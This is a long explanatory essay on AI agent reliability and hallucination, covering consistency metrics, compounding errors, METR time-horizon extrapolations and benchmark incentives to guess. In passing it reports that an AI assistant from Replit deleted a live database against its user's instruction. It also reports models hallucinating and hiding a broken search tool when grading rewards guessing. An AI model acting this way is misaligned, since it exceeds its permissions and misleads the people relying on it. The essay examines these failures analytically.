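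Whether reliability kept pace also depends on how one compares the two scales. From Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash, accuracy on the airline tasks rose from 59.0% to 80.8%, and overall reliability rose from 0.72 to 0.86. Reliability gained fewer points, but it started closer to the top, and both roughly halved their distance from a perfect score. On GAIA, reliability did lag by that second measure. The share of wrong answers fell by about 60%, and the shortfall in reliability fell by about 40%.

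An outside reviewer of the preprint wrote on the review site PREreview that the equal weights suit no particular use, since a bank cares far more about a wrong payment than about uneven running costs. The reviewer also asked the group to check whether its metrics are correlated, because correlated metrics would make the score count the same property twice. The strong link between predictability and accuracy suggests that this check is worth doing.

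### Corrections and limits

The group revised its results before the final version, partly because four readers independently spotted a mistake in the consistency formula. The original formula compared the variation between runs with the largest variation possible. But it applied a small-sample correction to the variation between runs, which inflated it by a factor of K/(K − 1) for K runs. Any task with mixed results therefore got a negative score, which the software rounded up to zero, so a task with four successes in five runs scored the same as one that succeeded about half the time.

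An early dashboard entry for GPT-5.2 at the xhigh setting, which gives the model more time to think, shows the effect. Its outcome consistency of 0.538 equals 14 out of 26, which fits a score based on the share of tasks on which every run agreed. The group's first announced range for outcome consistency, 0.30 to 0.75, dates from this period and is too pessimistic. Current scores, averaged over both benchmarks, run from 0.55 to 0.87.

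The researchers also found three problems with GAIA: agents could reach the correct answers in a file on the test machine, file paths revealed the benchmark's name, and agents often visited websites that host copies of the answers. They fixed all three, as well as a missing software component that had made agents fail every task involving a spreadsheet. By the study's definition, an agent that fails every spreadsheet task is perfectly consistent on them, so this fault could have raised consistency scores while lowering accuracy. After the fixes, the researchers still found that accuracy was improving faster than reliability.

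The study is limited to two benchmarks, with one harness for each, and the group has not yet tested products such as Claude Code that developers have tuned for real work. GPT-4o, which judged safety, makes mistakes. There are also too few airline tasks to confirm high reliability. Even if an agent succeeded in all 78 attempts, we could conclude only that its true failure rate was below about 4%, with 95% confidence.

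The evidence here also doesn't show that the scores predict failures in use. Rabanser and colleagues argue that their metrics would have warned of several well-known failures, such as when an assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database after its user had told it not to. But they made this argument in hindsight and did not run the tests on Replit's assistant.

The results also stop in May 2026. In late November, the dashboard had nothing on GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, and the group had not yet tested Claude Opus 4.8. The comparison therefore omits the models behind the steepest recent rise in capability.

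### Would enough capability make reliability follow?

In an appendix, Rabanser and colleagues argue against simply waiting for accuracy to rise. They grant that a model that is always right is also perfectly consistent and can safely claim total confidence, but they say this has little practical meaning below 100% accuracy. Current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve. Meanwhile, two models with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how much users can depend on them.

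The dashboard supports that last point. Two of its agents have similar accuracy, 50.3% and 52.8%, but their outcome consistency is 0.55 and 0.73. The argument about harder benchmarks is less convincing. It explains why test scores may never reach 100%, but a fixed job, such as applying an airline's refund policy, doesn't get harder when researchers write a new test. Accuracy on that job can keep rising until the distinction hardly matters, and on the 26 airline tasks it has risen a good part of the way there in two years.

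In *New Paper*, an essay that introduces the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say that agents acting alone where the stakes are high need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy (three to five nines). They doubt that agents built on language models are on course to reach that level. GPT-5.5, which had mixed results on 5 of 26 tasks, is clearly far from it.

The three researchers acknowledge that they might be wrong, because reliability can improve more slowly than accuracy and still improve quickly. Extending their trend in a straight line would bring agents to 100% reliability in about three years. They don't expect a straight line because they think each added nine will be about as hard as the one before, though their data can't yet test this. Even if they are right, the time each nine takes will also depend on how fast developers can do the work.

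## How long until AI can do long tasks with few errors?

A long task gives an agent many chances to fail. Suppose each step succeeds with probability p, one step's outcome doesn't affect the next, and the agent never repairs a mistake. The chance of completing n steps is then pⁿ. At 99% per step, an agent completes a 10-step task about 90% of the time, a 50-step task about 61% of the time, and a 69-step task about half the time. It completes a 500-step task less than 1% of the time.

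Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearranged the formula to find the longest task that an agent can finish with a required probability s, which is H = ln(s)/ln(p) steps.

| Success rate per step | Steps at 50% overall success | Steps at 99% overall success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | fewer than 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 100 |

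Each extra nine of accuracy per step makes the feasible task ten times as long, but going from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point to the score on a test of single steps. To double its 50% horizon from 100 steps to 200, an agent must raise its accuracy per step from 99.31% to 99.65%, and the next doubling takes it only to 99.83%. On a benchmark of short questions, progress would therefore appear to slow even as the length of feasible tasks kept doubling, which is the illusion the paper's title refers to.

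The table also shows that, at any given accuracy per step, an agent that must finish 99% of the time can take only about a seventieth as many steps as one that may fail half the time.

### How one mistake leads to another

In practice, an agent's steps are not independent. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, a model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, that would not have happened until turn 69.

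Accuracy per turn fell as the runs went on, either because the record of earlier turns was getting longer or because it contained mistakes. To separate the two causes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record with a chosen share of wrong answers and measured accuracy at turn 100. With a flawless record, very large models were nearly perfect. The more wrong answers the record contained, the more new mistakes the models made. The researchers call this self-conditioning, and making the model larger didn't reduce it. They suggest that it happens because training teaches a language model to continue a text in the way it began.

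Reasoning did help. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when the earlier answers were right. Training that rewards correct answers may have weakened the tendency to continue the pattern. Removing a model's earlier reasoning from the record between turns may also have helped. Deleting old turns reduced the problem for models without reasoning too, so people who build agents have a simple partial remedy.

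The researchers also measured how many numbers a model could add in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120, while models that answered without reasoning failed beyond about six. If GPT-5's errors were independent, its result would imply roughly one mistake in 10,000 additions. Real work is harder, because an agent must choose among many actions and some can't be undone. Still, compounding errors don't put a fixed limit on task length, since a change in training and method made the feasible task hundreds of times longer.

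However, agents still show self-conditioning. Sinha and colleagues found it on realistic benchmarks, including GAIA. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a study of agents that make business decisions, also reports that the failure rate rises during a task and that performance sometimes collapses within sixteen steps. Its projections should be treated with caution, because it projects 42% success after eight steps, while its average success rate of 0.61 per step would give about 2% if all steps were alike.

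### Do AI agents have a half-life?

Steps are hard to count in ordinary work because nobody agrees on what a step is. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Toby Ord (2025) avoided this problem by measuring tasks by how long they take a person, as METR does. He proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. If so, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, and the 50% time horizon is a half-life, as in radioactive decay.

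The model predicts the horizon at any success rate from the horizon at 50%. The 80% horizon is about a third as long, the 90% horizon a seventh, the 99% horizon a seventieth and the 99.9% horizon a seven-hundredth. Ord combined these ratios with METR's estimate at the time that horizons doubled every seven months. If an agent could do a task 50% of the time, agents would reach 80% on it about one year later and 99% about four years later. Each further nine, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, would take two more years. If horizons double every four months instead, reaching 99% takes about two years and each further nine about 13 months.

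Ord offered the constant failure rate as a rough regularity. He judged the fit by eye and found it better for some models than for others. It did not fit people, who completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks in METR's data. At a constant failure rate, they would have completed about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. People may be better than agents at repairing mistakes, or the average may mix strong workers with weak ones.

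Later analyses fitted curves that let the failure rate change during a task, and found that it seemed to decline. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that Ord now thinks agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate". A declining rate would make agents better at long tasks than their half-life suggests, but worse at short ones, because more of the failures would come early.

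Zhao argues that the curves can't show this. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half have a half-life of eight hours. An agent then fails 29% of its attempts in the first hour, but only about 9% of the surviving attempts in the ninth. The failure rate on each task stays constant, but by the ninth hour most attempts at the hard tasks have already failed, so nearly all the surviving attempts are at easy ones. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote, and Zhao proves that mixtures of this kind can reproduce any curve of METR's type that is not too steep.

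Repeated runs of the same task can help test whether the failure rate is constant. If it is constant within each task, two successful runs of a one-hour task are as likely as one successful run of a two-hour task, because both require two hours without a failure. This holds even when some tasks are harder than others, as long as the mix of difficulty is the same at every length. On METR's original tasks, Zhao found that five leading models succeeded twice on the same task more often than they succeeded once on a task twice as long. On the newer tasks, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. The failure rate may rise during a task, as in the experiments on self-conditioning, or human time may be an imprecise measure of difficulty.

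METR's figures support the second explanation at least in part. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If every run were a coin toss, all six would have the same result on only about 3% of tasks. A 50% horizon of two hours therefore reflects which two-hour tasks a model can do more than it reflects chance on any given task.

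### The gap between 50% and 80%

METR reads the 50% and 80% horizons off the same fitted curve. In its original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons. They doubled at nearly the same pace, every 204 and 207 days respectively.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon, as estimated by METR | 80% horizon if the failure rate were constant |
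|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 59 min | 15 min | 19 min |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 44 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 1 h 33 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | at least 16 h | 3 h 6 min | 5 h 9 min |

METR tested the first three models on its original tasks and Mythos Preview on the revised set. In every row, assuming a constant failure rate overstates the 80% horizon. The overstatement is small for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models Ord had data on, but more than threefold for Opus 4.5.

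The 80% horizon has also risen unevenly. When METR published GPT-5's result, tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that the best earlier models had an 80% horizon of 20 minutes. Between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, the 80% horizon rose by only two minutes, although the 50% horizon doubled. Opus 4.5's 50% figure, usually rounded to 4 hours 50 minutes as in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), therefore overstated its gain in reliability. By Mythos Preview, the 80% horizon had caught up. Over the 14 months in the table, it doubled about 3.6 times, or roughly once every four months, though the change of tasks makes this approximate.

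Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that no data exist for success rates of 95% or 99%. He is right, and METR says much the same about its own tasks. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, but it bases this on the similarity between the 50% and 80% trends.

### Extrapolating to 99%

Estimating when AI will reach 99% reliability requires extrapolation. METR's curve is S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where S is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the 50% horizon and β determines how steeply success falls. For Mythos Preview, h is 960 minutes and the 80% horizon is 186 minutes, so β is ln 4/ln(960/186), or about 0.84. The 99% horizon is h divided by 99^(1/β), which is 960/230, or about 4 minutes. Ord's assumption of a constant failure rate gives 960/69, or about 14 minutes.

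To reach eight hours, roughly a working day, the horizon has to double about 6.8 times from 4 minutes, or about 5.1 times from 14 minutes. The table shows the same calculation for other success rates. The optimistic end of each range assumes a constant failure rate, and the other end uses METR's curve.

| Required success rate | Horizon of Mythos Preview | Doublings needed to reach 8 hours | Months, doubling every 4 months | Months, doubling every 7 months |
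|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 h 6 min | 1.4 | 5 | 10 |
| 90% | 1 h 11 min to 2 h 26 min | 1.7 to 2.8 | 7 to 11 | 12 to 19 |
| 99% | 4 to 14 min | 5.1 to 6.8 | 20 to 27 | 36 to 48 |
| 99.9% | 16 to 83 seconds | 8.4 to 10.8 | 34 to 43 | 59 to 76 |

Counting from April 2026, agents would do day-long software tasks with 99% success between December 2027 and July 2028 at the faster pace, and between April 2029 and April 2030 at the slower one. They would reach 99.9%, which Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan consider the minimum for unsupervised high-stakes work, in 2029 at the faster pace or in 2031 to 2032 at the slower one. METR can check the faster pace soon, since at that pace the 80% horizon would reach eight hours by about September 2026.

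Newer evidence could shift these dates in either direction. If task horizons keep doubling every 89 days, METR's figure for the period since 2024, the date for a 99% success rate moves up to the second half of 2027. In November, METR reported on 11 weeks of work with Anthropic's internal data. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier on easily measured tasks, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If horizons now doubled every two months, the wait would be 10 to 14 months from April 2026. This projection is speculative because METR's estimate concerns one company's test scores and doesn't directly measure progress toward a 99% success rate.

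Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* suggests slower progress. It compares METR-style projections with OpenAI's data on how its staff use AI for their own work. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that the AI completed with 80% success grew far more slowly than the projections implied. Records of real work are better evidence than a test suite for judging when firms can rely on agents, although OpenAI's research staff are not typical users.

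### Why the dates are so uncertain

The starting point is the weakest part of the calculation, because Mythos Preview's 50% horizon of 16 hours is only a lower bound. If the true figure were 24 hours and the 80% horizon stayed the same, a constant failure rate would imply a 99% horizon of 21 minutes instead of 14. On METR's curve, the 99% horizon would fall from 4 minutes to under 2, because the curve would be flatter. The model would then appear less reliable on short tasks even though it did better on long ones.

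This has happened with real models. Applying METR's curve to the table of 80% horizons gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet a 99% horizon of 38 seconds and Opus 4.5 one of about 7 seconds. The curve is fitted mainly to tasks lasting minutes and hours, so it is probably a poor guide to reliability near 99%. That is more likely than a much stronger model having become five times worse at very short tasks.

The uncertainty is large even at a 50% success rate. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, noted that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. The two ends are 3.7 doublings apart, or about 15 months of progress at the faster pace. Lee quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy".

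METR says on its website that it doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could spoil the result. If the automatic scoring is wrong on two short tasks in every hundred, a perfect agent scores 98% and appears never to reach 99%. Even with flawless tasks, it takes about 300 successes in a row to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%.

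Task length may also be a poor guide to difficulty in the range that contains Mythos Preview's 99% horizon. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI models on 228 tasks and estimated from the data how difficulty rises with the time a task takes humans. It hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, and both estimates of Mythos Preview's 99% horizon, 4 and 14 minutes, fall in that range. A small improvement could therefore carry the horizon to 30 minutes. Reaching eight hours would then take four more doublings, or 16 months at the faster pace and 28 at the slower one. For the same reason, though, the present 99% horizon could be almost anywhere between 2 and 30 minutes.

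All of this concerns software tasks that a computer can score. In a January note on the limits of its measure, METR (2026) reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to use a computer by looking at the screen. At four months per doubling, that gap equals about two years of progress. Nathan Witkin adds in *Against the METR graph* that few of METR's tasks carry a serious penalty for a single mistake, as making a payment or deleting a file might. METR says its eight-hour tasks are ones a newcomer without background knowledge could do in eight hours, which is less than an experienced employee does in a day.

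Agents may also become reliable in ways the extrapolation leaves out. It assumes that the curve keeps its shape as models improve, but developers could target rare errors directly or have several runs vote on each step.

### What workers accept

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) at MIT FutureTech tested language models on tasks from ordinary jobs. They drew more than 6,000 tasks from the US Labor Department's catalogue of occupations, choosing ones in which a language model could save at least 10% of a worker's time. They had 41 models answer concrete examples of these tasks, and people with experience of the work rated whether a manager would accept each answer. The more than 60,000 ratings used a scale from 1 to 9, on which a 7 means that the answer is good enough to use without edits.

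Across all models, 60% of answers met that standard. The rate ranged from 50% in legal work to 69% in installation, maintenance and repair, where the study covered only tasks with a written component. The best models succeeded on about 60% of 1.5-hour tasks in spring 2024 and just over 70% by the third quarter of 2025. Over that period, the failure rate was halving every 2.2 to 2.8 years. The longest task feasible at 80% success never exceeded about five minutes.

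Task length mattered much less than in METR's tests. A tenfold increase in length lowered the success rate by about 7 percentage points, whereas on METR's curve for Mythos Preview, going from 1.6 hours to 16 lowers it from 87% to 50%. In about half of the job families, longer tasks were not measurably harder. Failures in those families can't come mainly from errors that compound over time, so making agents better at long tasks may not fix them.

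Because success in the study hardly depends on task length, a small rise in the success rate greatly increases the length of task that AI can complete 70% of the time. Mertens and colleagues found that the feasible length at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months. That looks faster than METR's trend, but it can result from small gains in the success rate, so the researchers prefer to measure progress by the success rate itself.

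They project that by 2030, models will produce minimally acceptable answers on 88% to 97% of attempts at most tasks, and average-quality work on 85% to 96%. Near-perfect success at average quality could come by 2035. A rough calculation for 1.5-hour tasks gives a similar date. The success rate on these tasks rose from 60% to 70% in five quarters, which raised the odds of success from 1.5 to 1 to 2.3 to 1. A 99% success rate requires odds 42 times higher, which would take until about 2036 at the same pace. The extrapolation from METR's data reaches 99% on tasks of that length sooner, between early 2027 and late 2028.

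A gap of more than seven years is too large to be statistical noise, and much of it probably comes from how the two studies define success. METR's agents can run their code and try again, and a computer scores the result. The models in the MIT study had to answer in text of no more than 700 words, without opening files or asking anyone a question, and had to satisfy a human judge. Managers send back some work even from competent people, so 99% acceptance may be a stricter standard than any worker meets. On the other hand, the researchers gave the models all the information they needed, which an employer can't always do.

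Mertens and colleagues call their projection a fast scenario, because growth in computing power may slow, and conclude that governments have several years to adapt. But the newest models in their study date from the third quarter of 2025, just before Anthropic's progress became about twice as fast, according to METR's report. If that acceleration extends to office work, governments have less time than Mertens and colleagues conclude.

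METR's latest tests give some reason to doubt that it does. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented a METR update that added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that call for judgment. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful.

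## Why do language models still state falsehoods, and can it be fixed?

Users can miss a hallucination more easily than a stalled agent. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) traced hallucinations to the statistics of pre-training and to tests that give a model no credit for admitting ignorance. Neither cause makes hallucination inevitable. But the simplest remedy is for a model to answer fewer questions, so a lower rate of falsehoods doesn't always mean a more useful system.

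### How true text can produce false statements

Pre-training fits a model to a large body of text, so that the model produces each kind of statement about as often as it appears in the text. Even if everything in the text is true, a model that matches it has to produce new statements, and some of them will be false. A model could avoid all errors by only repeating its training examples, or by answering every question with "I don't know", but then it would not match the way people write.

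Kalai and colleagues made this precise with a yes-or-no test. Take a pile of statements, half of them true ones from the training source and half picked at random from all the plausible false ones. Any language model can act as a judge of which is which. It accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible falsehoods, and otherwise rejects it. The paper proves that

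error rate in generating ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − V/E − δ

Here V is the number of valid statements, usually far smaller than E, as with a person's birthday, which has one correct answer and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, is the difference between the share of real text and the share of the model's output that lie above the threshold. Pre-training keeps δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its training score just by scaling some of its probabilities up or down.

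The proof is based on the judge's two kinds of mistake. Suppose it wrongly accepts a fraction f of the false statements. The model gives each of those a probability above 1/E, so together they make up at least a fraction f of the model's output. Suppose the judge also wrongly rejects true statements that account for a fraction g of real text. If the model matches real text, low-probability statements account for about a fraction g of its output too. Each has a probability of at most 1/E, so true ones can make up no more than V/E of the model's output, and the rest of that fraction is false. The model's error rate is therefore at least f + g, less the two corrections. Since each kind of statement makes up half the pile, f + g is twice the judge's error rate.

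Language models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns, which let them easily distinguish correct spellings from incorrect ones. Birthdays follow no pattern, so if someone's birthday is missing from a model's training text, the model can do no better than chance at identifying whether a given date is correct, and nearly every date it generates will be wrong.

The number of such gaps depends on how often facts appear in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays in it appear exactly once, a model that has only been pre-trained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of a sample seen only once to estimate how much the sample had missed. The model may well remember the birthdays it saw once, but their number indicates how many others it never saw. Einstein's birthday and the capitals of countries appear many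 times, and models rarely get them wrong. The full theorem subtracts a term for sampling noise, so the guaranteed minimum error is lower for small data sets. It falls from 20% to about 8% with a million training examples, but only to about 19% with a billion.

An earlier theorem by Kalai and Vempala was less closely tied to truth. As *Innovation* (2026) points out, it counted only what the source documents contain as fact, so a true sentence missing from Wikipedia would be a hallucination for a model trained on Wikipedia. The 2025 version instead divides statements into valid and false ones, but it doesn't settle how to classify doubtful cases.

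The paper lists Marcus's explanation, distribution shift, as one of several further causes, along with errors in the training text, problems too hard for any computer, and models badly suited to a task. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 gets the right answer by spelling the word out. So better models can remove some of these errors. But a model can't learn a birthday that nobody has published through scaling or any of Marcus's new ideas, so its only honest reply is that it doesn't know.

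### Why models keep guessing

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but the usual tests discourage it. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine mark every answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". Under that grading, even a guess with a one-in-365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining to answer. The tenth can give partial credit, but it may still score "I don't know" below a passable answer that contains hallucinations.

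*Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI's summary of the paper, compares two of OpenAI's small models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last three rows below follow from its figures.

| SimpleQA | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Right, as a share of questions answered | 46% | 24% |
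| Points per 100 questions if an error costs 1 | −4 | −51 |
| Points per 100 questions if an error costs 9 | −212 | −651 |

A leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy would put o4-mini first, although it gave almost three times as many false answers.

Kalai and colleagues propose that a wrong answer should lose t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence below which a model should decline to answer. A right answer earns one point and "I don't know" earns zero. If an answer has probability c of being right, giving it earns an average of c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t) points, which is above zero only if c is greater than t. The penalty for an error is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 at 75% (misprinted as 2 in the 2025 paper) and 9 at 90%. With the 90% threshold, an answer given at 95% confidence earns half a point on average, one at 90% earns nothing, and one at 80% loses a point.

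With either penalty in the table, a program that always declined to answer would beat both models. The comparison is harsh, because the models' instructions didn't mention a penalty for errors. The researchers therefore want each question to state how it will be scored, which they call an open rubric. An invented weight limit for a lift does more harm than an invented acronym, and a model can't adjust its caution to the stakes unless the prompt specifies them.

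*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026, the version published in Nature) tests a simple way to reduce guessing. The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the 4,326 SimpleQA questions. Each model answered each question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and declined to answer if they didn't. The method reduced both false and correct answers in all four models, so a developer trying to maximise accuracy would reject it. The researchers report that with open rubrics, the scores favoured adopting it.

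The experiment shows the direction of the incentive that accuracy scores give developers, but not its strength. OpenAI released GPT-5-thinking-mini even though it was two points less accurate than o4-mini, so developers can evidently put other goals first. Blaming the whole field's benchmarks is also convenient for a developer, and three of the four researchers did this work at OpenAI.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

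Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli argued in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) that every language model must hallucinate, whatever its design or training. Every model is a computer program, and their method, diagonalisation, roughly works by numbering all such programs and all possible questions. It then defines the right answer to question n so that it differs from the answers the first n models give. The fifth model is therefore wrong on question 5 and every later question, and every other model fails in the same way from the question with its own number onwards.

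The proof works only if "I don't know" counts as an error. Otherwise, a program could avoid hallucinating by always giving that reply. Kalai and colleagues describe a slightly more useful system that also never hallucinates, which answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and otherwise declines to answer. OpenAI wrote that accuracy will never reach 100%, because nobody can find the answers to some questions, but that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can abstain. The Decoder misread OpenAI as conceding that hallucinations will always be part of language models.

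Even if abstaining counts as failure, a model can fail on infinitely many questions and still fail rarely. For example, hardly any user would notice if a model failed on every question longer than a million words and on no others. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He et al., 2025) proves that enough good training data can bring the probability of hallucination arbitrarily close to zero, even though the model still fails on infinitely many questions. The theorem assumes nothing about patterns in language, so it could require an impossibly large amount of data. But it shows that diagonalisation can't explain the errors people actually encounter.

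*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes from the inevitability proof that models can't eliminate their own hallucinations, so they need outside help such as search tools and human checks. The advice is sensible, but the proof gives little support for the part about tools, because a model joined to a fixed database is still a computer program and the same argument applies to it.

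Sikka and Sikka (2025) argue in *Hallucination Stations* that if a task needs more steps than a language model performs, the model can get it right only by luck. A transformer, the design behind most language models, processes an input of N tokens (words or parts of words) in roughly N² × d operations, where d is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. One small Llama model performed about 109 billion operations on any 17-token prompt, whatever the prompt asked. A second model cannot always check the first, either. To confirm by brute force that a route through 20 cities is the shortest, it would have to compare about 10¹⁷ routes.

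The principle is sound, but it rules out less than Sikka and Sikka claim. One of their examples, multiplying two n-by-n matrices, takes about n³ steps by the ordinary method. A prompt containing both matrices has at least 2n² tokens, so the model performs at least 4n⁴ × d operations, more than the task requires. Having enough operations doesn't guarantee a correct answer, but the operation count no longer rules one out. Reasoning models also repeat the whole computation for every token they write. Sikka and Sikka reply that each step still has the same limit and that the token budget is too small for many tasks. They are right about the budget for the hardest tasks.

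An agent can also write a short program and run it, and the program can take as many steps as it needs. Sikka and Sikka accept that several models working together can do more than one, and mention composite systems as a possible remedy. They also define hallucination broadly, including correct answers that a model reached without doing the required work. A model that replies "this is too large for me to compute" fails at the task but states nothing false.

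### How often do current models state falsehoods?

Published rates of false statements vary from below 1% to 86%, largely because they measure different things. The highest come from closed-book tests, in which a model answers hard factual questions from memory. For one such test, AA-Omniscience, the blog Live in the Future lists rates of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. Artificial Analysis, which runs the test, defines the rate as the share of questions a model answered falsely instead of declining, out of those it didn't get right. GPT-5.5 got 57% of the questions right, so it answered about 37% of all questions falsely (86% of the other 43%).

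Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, by contrast, often declines to answer. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the model's system card (a developer's safety report on a model), says that it answered "Unsure" to 55.2% of the questions on a multilingual factual test and had the lowest error rate of the models compared, at 12.1%. If its remaining answers were right, it got about 33% of the questions right and was wrong on 27% of those it tried to answer. A firm that gave it 1,000 such questions and had staff handle only the 552 "Unsure" ones would still pass on 121 false answers.

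Language models state falsehoods much less often on the mix of questions people normally ask. According to the website Aigazine, OpenAI tested three versions of GPT-5 on thousands of prompts that imitated real ChatGPT conversations, and used an AI grader with web access to check the models' claims.

| Model | Claims that were wrong | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
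| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

Progress wasn't steady: GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5. The two columns differ so much because a response contains many claims. If each claim independently has a 0.8% chance of being wrong, an answer with seven claims has a 5.5% chance of containing an error, and a report with 100 claims has a 55% chance. An error rate that is tolerable for a quick question can therefore be too high for a long document.

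OpenAI gave a much higher figure when it launched GPT-5. Creative Collaboration's *OpenAI says GPT-5 hallucinates less* (2025) reports that 9.6% of the model's claims were incorrect, compared with 12.9% for GPT-4o. The difference between 9.6% and 1.1% isn't evidence of progress, because both figures are for GPT-5 and the versions and tests may differ.

For its newer models, OpenAI has mostly published comparisons with older ones. Claimer's *Public evidence library* records OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on prompts about medicine, law and finance. Without a starting rate, a user can't tell whether that means going from roughly 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that Astra made substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol on conversations in which users had reported a mistake by an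 earlier model. This test favours new models because it uses conversations in which older models failed. A new model that made just as many mistakes, but on different questions, could look better than the models it replaced. OpenAI warns against reading the results as error rates in normal use.

In long conversations, a model's earlier mistakes may also lead to new ones, an effect called self-conditioning. Neither measure in the Astra card tracks how the error rate changes as a conversation gets longer.

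### Does search solve the problem?

A model with a search engine can look up the birthday it never learned, and several studies that Kalai and colleagues cite found that search reduces hallucination. But search doesn't help with miscounted letters, and a model that has learned to guess will still guess when the search finds nothing. OpenAI tested an extreme case by giving its models tasks that needed a search while the search tool was broken, then counting how often the final answer didn't mention the broken tool. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol omitted this ten times as often as Astra, so developers can train a model to be more honest about a failed search.

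For a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025, before GPT-5 was released. They assessed about 3,000 search-assisted answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. That figure includes missing or misleading sources, which affected 31% of answers, so it is not a hallucination rate, though it is often taken for one. Major accuracy problems affected 20% of answers, which is far too many for a news service, even if some of those were outdated facts and not invented ones. The broadcasters also have a stake in how AI companies use their journalism.

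### Invented legal citations

The best-known examples of hallucination come from court filings. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited six cases ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of court decisions about such fabrications, and it had several hundred entries by the end of 2025.

These entries prove that the harm is real and that professionals don't always check. They can't show how often AI invents a case, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI. If lawyers used AI four times as much while its error rate halved, the number of invented citations would double. The count also depends on what gets caught. An opposing lawyer can look up a case and find that it doesn't exist, but may miss a subtle misreading of a real one. Judges have also learned to look for the problem, which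 raises the count even if lawyers' habits stay the same.

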